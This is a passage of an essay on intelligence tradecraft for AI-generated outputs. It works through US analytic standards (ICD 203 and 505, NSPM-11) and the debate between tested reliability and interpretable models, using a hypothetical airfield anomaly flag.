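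Ellison also thinks analysts can't leave these questions to specialists, who may have a financial or professional interest in making a tool look impressive. This is a fair warning about the expert briefings that Hughes and colleagues recommend. An expert who helped build the launcher detector would know its weaknesses best, but a minister should also hear from someone who would lose nothing by pointing them out.

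## American analytic standards and whether reliability can replace explanation

American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, a standard much like PHIA's that applies to all 18 of the country's intelligence organisations. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees these organisations. Its web page *IC Analytic Standards* dates the standards to 2007 and lists the director's reapprovals in 2015 and 2023. The directive doesn't mention AI, but later rules tie AI to it, so an analyst who uses a model's output must still write an assessment that complies with the directive.

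### What Directive 203 requires

The directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine "tradecraft standards" for how analysts reason and write.

Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources and methods. Relevant factors include accuracy, completeness, age, possible deception and the technical details of collection, as well as a source's access, motives, bias and expertise. They must give the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgement, and explain what makes them uncertain. (The seven bands of probability resemble the British ones, though the American "unlikely" runs from 20% to 45%.)

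The directive also requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from assumptions, which are suppositions that frame or support an argument, and from judgements, which are conclusions. Analysts must state any assumption on which an argument depends and explain what follows if that assumption is wrong.

Analysts must also weigh plausible alternative explanations, especially when an unlikely event would have grave consequences. They must argue coherently and acknowledge significant evidence against their conclusions. The directive does not require them to explain how a source's mind or a camera works.

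### A flag at an airfield

Suppose a model compares each new satellite image of an air base with the previous 18 months of images and scores how unusual it looks. One morning it flags a base with a score of 0.97, without an explanation.

| Requirement | What the flag and its records supply | What the analyst has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Source quality | Satellite, time, model version, test results | Whether the adversary could have staged the change |
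| Uncertainty | How often earlier flags proved useful | A probability for this base, and the reasons for doubt |
| Evidence apart from judgement | The fact that the model flagged this image | Any claim about what is happening at the base |
| Alternatives | Nothing | A deployment, an exercise, runway repairs, a faulty image |
| Argument | One premise | The rest of the argument, and the evidence against it |

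The test results need more care than those of a tank detector, because "unusual" has no fixed meaning. Suppose analysts investigated 500 of the model's flags and found that the base looked different from normal in 450 cases, but that the difference mattered militarily in only 30. The model's accuracy is 90% if any real difference counts as a correct flag, but 6% if the difference must matter militarily. Quoting the 90% figure to support a claim about military activity would break the directive's rule on describing sources, even though the figure is correct.

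The underlying information is only that a certain model flagged a certain image. "Unusual activity at the base" is the model's conclusion, though an analyst could also easily present it as evidence. That conclusion assumes the past 18 months were normal. If the runway was closed for most of that time, ordinary flying would now look unusual.

Next, the analyst opens the image. If it shows twelve bombers that weren't there last week, the assessment can cite the bombers, and the model's reasons for flagging the image hardly matter. If the analyst sees nothing odd, the flag is the only evidence, and being unable to explain it becomes a serious problem. The model may have picked up a faint change that people miss, or it may have reacted to the angle of the sun. The analyst can justify sending another satellite to look, but can't write a coherent argument that the base is preparing for anything.

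The directive also requires analysts to explain changes from earlier assessments. A flag can appear because engineers updated the model, even if nothing at the base has changed. The analyst can check by running the old version of the model on the new image, if someone kept that version.

### Treating the model as a source

Intelligence agencies have always used sources whose thinking they can't inspect. An agent inside a foreign ministry may be unable to explain why he thinks his minister is bluffing, and his handler judges him partly by his access and his record. Many Western services grade a source from A (completely reliable) to F (reliability cannot be judged), and grade each report separately from 1 (confirmed) to 6 (truth cannot be judged).

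An analyst could grade the airfield model in the same way. A model with a long record on similar bases might get a B, while this morning's uncorroborated flag gets a 6. A model installed last week gets an F, whatever its maker claims, because F means there is no basis for a grade.

The comparison with an agent has limits. A handler can ask the agent how he knows, and "my cousin fuels the aircraft" is an answer that somebody can check. An agent's mistakes also affect only his own reports, but a fault in a widely used model can produce the same error at fifty bases on the same morning, and the fifty B-rated reports would then look like a pattern.

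*AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* by a counterintelligence analyst with the pen name Martin, broadens the comparison by describing all intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service because they can't sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or watch enemy missiles themselves. On this view, a president already depends on reasoning he has no time to reconstruct, and a model adds another step of delegation. But a president can summon the analyst, demand reasons, and dismiss an analyst who gives bad ones. If the analyst delegates the sense-making to a model and can't explain its answer, questioning the analyst won't give the president the reasons behind it.

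### What the newer rules add

ODNI's separate directive on AI, Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), requires agencies to audit their AI periodically, keep testing it for unexpected changes in performance, and list each model in a registry. Agencies must be able to trace data from a model's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Staff must be able to challenge and reject a model's findings, and they remain responsible for any analysis that uses those findings. Where relevant, agencies must design AI so that analysts can comply with Directive 203.

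These duties would help with the airfield, because the registry should identify the model and the data trail should lead back to the image. The directive doesn't itself require a model to give reasons for an output, but it tells agencies to follow the intelligence community's AI ethics framework, which favours explainable methods where possible.

Directive 505 also requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. In Breaking Defense, Whitworth, then NGA's director, described a template that labels the agency's AI-made products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). He said "no human hands" took part in producing or sending them. The label is a useful warning that nobody has checked the product, but it doesn't show how good the model is, and it can easily be lost when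 an analyst copies the finding into another report.

NGA's accreditation scheme, launched as a pilot, assesses the quality of models by evaluating how a programme develops and tests them (NGA, 2024). This resembles a factory inspection, which makes faulty products less likely but doesn't examine each one. In GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*, Whitworth said he wanted everyone to use the same standards for measures such as accuracy, precision and location error. Users still have to judge whether those results are good enough for their purpose. A 30-metre error does no harm when an analyst is counting bombers, but it could send a missile into the wrong building.

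In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, including that it should be "traceable". This means that relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and that its methods, data sources and design documents should be open to audit. A manufacturer could meet this standard with good records and still be unable to explain why its program flagged a particular airfield. The principle's present status is unclear. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons incorporated it, but in June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of that directive within 90 days. A program that only flags airfields isn't a weapon, so the directive wouldn't cover it in any case.

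Trump's order came in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some the designers didn't intend. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a set of objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct it. The airfield model could meet all four definitions without anyone knowing why it flagged the base, so the memorandum favours tested reliability over explanation.

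The memorandum also rescinded its predecessor, National Security Memorandum 25, on which Directive 505 relies for its list of restricted uses. The framework issued with Memorandum 25 had barred agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI without sufficiently warning readers. Directive 505 imposes its own duty to notify recipients, which doesn't depend on the framework but has broader exceptions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does make demands on testing, giving agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for evaluating and verifying AI.

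The White House also wants agencies to quickly adopt the newest models from several vendors, which makes reliability harder to test because each new model arrives without a record in the field. Suppose analysts can verify ten of a model's flags a month, and the agency replaces the model after six months. Even if all 60 flags verified by then were correct, the true share of wrong flags could still be almost 5%, at the 95% confidence level.

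### Proposals for new tradecraft

In his two June 2026 essays, Ellison suggests that analysts should treat AI-facilitated and AI-generated outputs differently. AI-facilitated outputs come from automating work that analysts could do themselves, such as counting aircraft, while AI-generated outputs come from patterns that people could not have found unaided. Ellison thinks it may be enough to compare a sample of facilitated outputs with results that people produced by hand. Analysts cannot make this comparison for generated outputs, so they have to rely on his questions about a tool's training data and the meaning of its output.

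The distinction is practical, but Ellison defines it in two ways. Sometimes it depends on whether a person could do the task, and sometimes on the technique, in which case machine learning counts as generating its outputs. These tests classify an aircraft detector differently, because it uses machine learning and nobody can read its weights, but a person could count the aircraft. Whether a person could do the task is a much more useful test for deciding how to check an output.

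*Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* adds that a model's "predictions" are statistical estimates, and lists limits that remain even when the data are good. Estimates are more accurate for the average of a group than for any one member. They don't reveal causes, and they seldom hold for the future if outside conditions change. A later event that matches a prediction doesn't prove the prediction was sound, because the match may be luck. If aircraft from the flagged base attack next week, the analyst should raise the model's grade only a little.

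Others want to change the report itself. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that the finished document leaves out the most valuable parts of an analyst's work, such as the rival hypotheses considered and the biases weighed. It proposes that agencies use AI to record each step and deliver a searchable, auditable log instead of a summary. Such a log would have helped anyone trying to find the old note about the Minab school. It would be less useful to a minister, and Directive 203 still requires a clear main message at the start. If a language model writes the entries, the reasons it gives may also differ from those that produced its answers.

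Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, calls generative AI the first "cognitive technology" that intelligence agencies have adopted, because it does tasks such as forming hypotheses and summarising. If the rival explanations for the flag all come from a model, the report will contain the list that the standard on alternatives requires, even if no person has thought about what the model left out. A reviewer could ask analysts to write their own list before they see the model's.

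### The case for tested reliability

The best-known argument for accepting opaque models comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), by Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium steadies mood. They use both because the drugs work. London argues that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, verified accuracy can matter more than an explanation.

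The history of heart medicine supports him. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. The treatment was untested, but it looked safe because there was a good explanation for it. Such beats were associated with sudden death, and the drugs did suppress them. In a large American trial, however, more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo.

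Nathan Wood, a philosopher who writes on military ethics, applies similar caution to armed forces in *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024). He argues that explainability mainly helps the people who design systems and find their faults, and is far less important to those who use them in the field. It may even do harm, because a user who sees an explanation may expect fewer mistakes. He thinks good cooperation between people and machines matters more. He doesn't oppose explainable AI but warns against expecting too much of it. The experiments in which explanations led people to accept more wrong advice give his warning some support.

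London himself would limit a system to the tasks for which somebody has validated it. This condition is harder to meet in war than in a hospital. Suppose a model is wrong in a share *e* of tested cases, and a share *m* of new cases resemble the tested ones. Nobody knows how it performs on the rest, so its overall error rate *E* could be anywhere in the range

$$me\le E\le me+(1-m)$$

If the tested error rate is 2% and 90% of new cases are like the tests, the overall error rate is between 1.8% and 11.8%, because the error rate on the other 10% could be anywhere from zero to 100%. An enemy will try to increase the share of unfamiliar cases by changing its behavior, a problem that doesn't arise when treating headaches with aspirin.

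Deciding what counts as "like the tests" is also difficult. A base in a new country may have runways like those of the tested bases but different soil. The test results probably still apply if the model relies on runways, but not if it relies on the colour of the soil, so somebody has to find out which it uses. Reliability therefore can't entirely replace explanation, although, as Wood suggests, the testers may need the explanation more than the officer on duty.

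Human experts are the other standard comparison, since an experienced analyst may recognise a missile site without being able to explain how. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, argued in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that it should be trusted only when the expert's surroundings are regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice with feedback to learn them. These conditions are also a good test for a model. Many human experts do not meet them, including those who forecast the decisions of foreign leaders.

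### The case for reasons

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, takes nearly the opposite position in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She objects to explanations added afterwards as much as to opaque models. She argues that an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, so an explanation offered alongside the model must be wrong in some cases. She wants developers to build models whose actual calculation a person can follow.

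She also disputes that this reduces accuracy. American courts have used a secret commercial score called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will offend again. Rudin describes a short list of rules, based on little more than age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately. This is strong evidence for tabular data, where each entry is a meaningful fact, but weaker evidence for images, where a single pixel means nothing. Her research group has also built image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. An analyst could see that such a model labelled an aircraft a bomber because its tail resembled the tail in a particular training picture, and could disagree.

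Readable reasons also help people catch bad inputs. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found a wrong answer in his COMPAS questionnaire after a parole board turned him down. He could have recalculated his score with an open formula, but the company kept the weights secret, so he couldn't show how much the error had affected it. He recognised the error, though, because he knew his own record, whereas the officers who approved the Minab strike had no such knowledge of the building.

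A model can also be too large to interpret, as RYAN was with its 40,000 weights. A rule list for airfields would have to be short to be useful, but an enemy who obtained such a short list could easily evade it, for example by hiding fuel lorries if one of the rules counted them.

The legal argument for reasons is partly about the person a decision may harm. A patient who takes lithium has agreed to it and hopes to benefit, but a man whom a model places on a target list has not agreed. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a related puzzle in 1977, in which a thousand people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The chance that any one spectator got in free is 50.1%, so a civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities could apparently find against all of them, including those who paid. Most people think this would be unjust, because the figure contains no evidence about the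 particular spectator. A target list that is 90% accurate raises the same worry about each person on it.

The puzzle suggests that before a strike on a person, somebody should look for evidence that would be different if he were innocent. It doesn't prove that statistics can never justify an attack, since soldiers aren't judges, and how much to trust an eyewitness also depends on how reliable eyewitnesses generally are.

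After a mistaken strike, an inquiry has to decide whether the commander acted reasonably given what was known at the time, and it can do this without knowing how the model reached its output. Outsiders can check a reason like "The model had a 2% error rate at bases like this one, and an analyst confirmed the bombers in the image," but not one like "The score was 0.97." Legal accountability therefore requires a record of why people relied on a model, which is less than Rudin asks for but more than a test result alone.

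### Vehicles, attacks and intentions

London's side has the better case for vehicle detection, because testers can collect thousands of verified images and an analyst can usually look at the picture. Explanations are still useful to the testers. Rudin's approach is most attractive for close distinctions, such as telling one type of tank from another, where an analyst can inspect the part of the vehicle that decided the classification.

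Test results can justify relying on attack forecasts where attacks are common, but only while the enemy keeps behaving the same way. Readable reasons help analysts see when that behavior may make the forecasts less reliable. Raven Sentry, for example, gave more weight to dark nights. An analyst who knew this and heard that insurgents had acquired night-vision goggles could expect worse forecasts before any had failed. Someone who saw only the scores would need weeks of bad forecasts to notice. Where there is no record of test results, as with RYAN, users can judge only the reasons.

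Neither side offers a model that an analyst should simply believe about a leader's intentions. There are few past cases to test it on, and even afterwards nobody may know whether the leader was bluffing or changed his mind. An interpretable model has the same problem, because it needs such cases to learn its rules. A model can still be useful for generating hypotheses or finding overlooked evidence, because an analyst can check either without trusting the model. For example, one hypothesis might be that the twelve bombers came to the airfield because the runway at their home base is under repair, which an analyst could test with a photograph of that runway.
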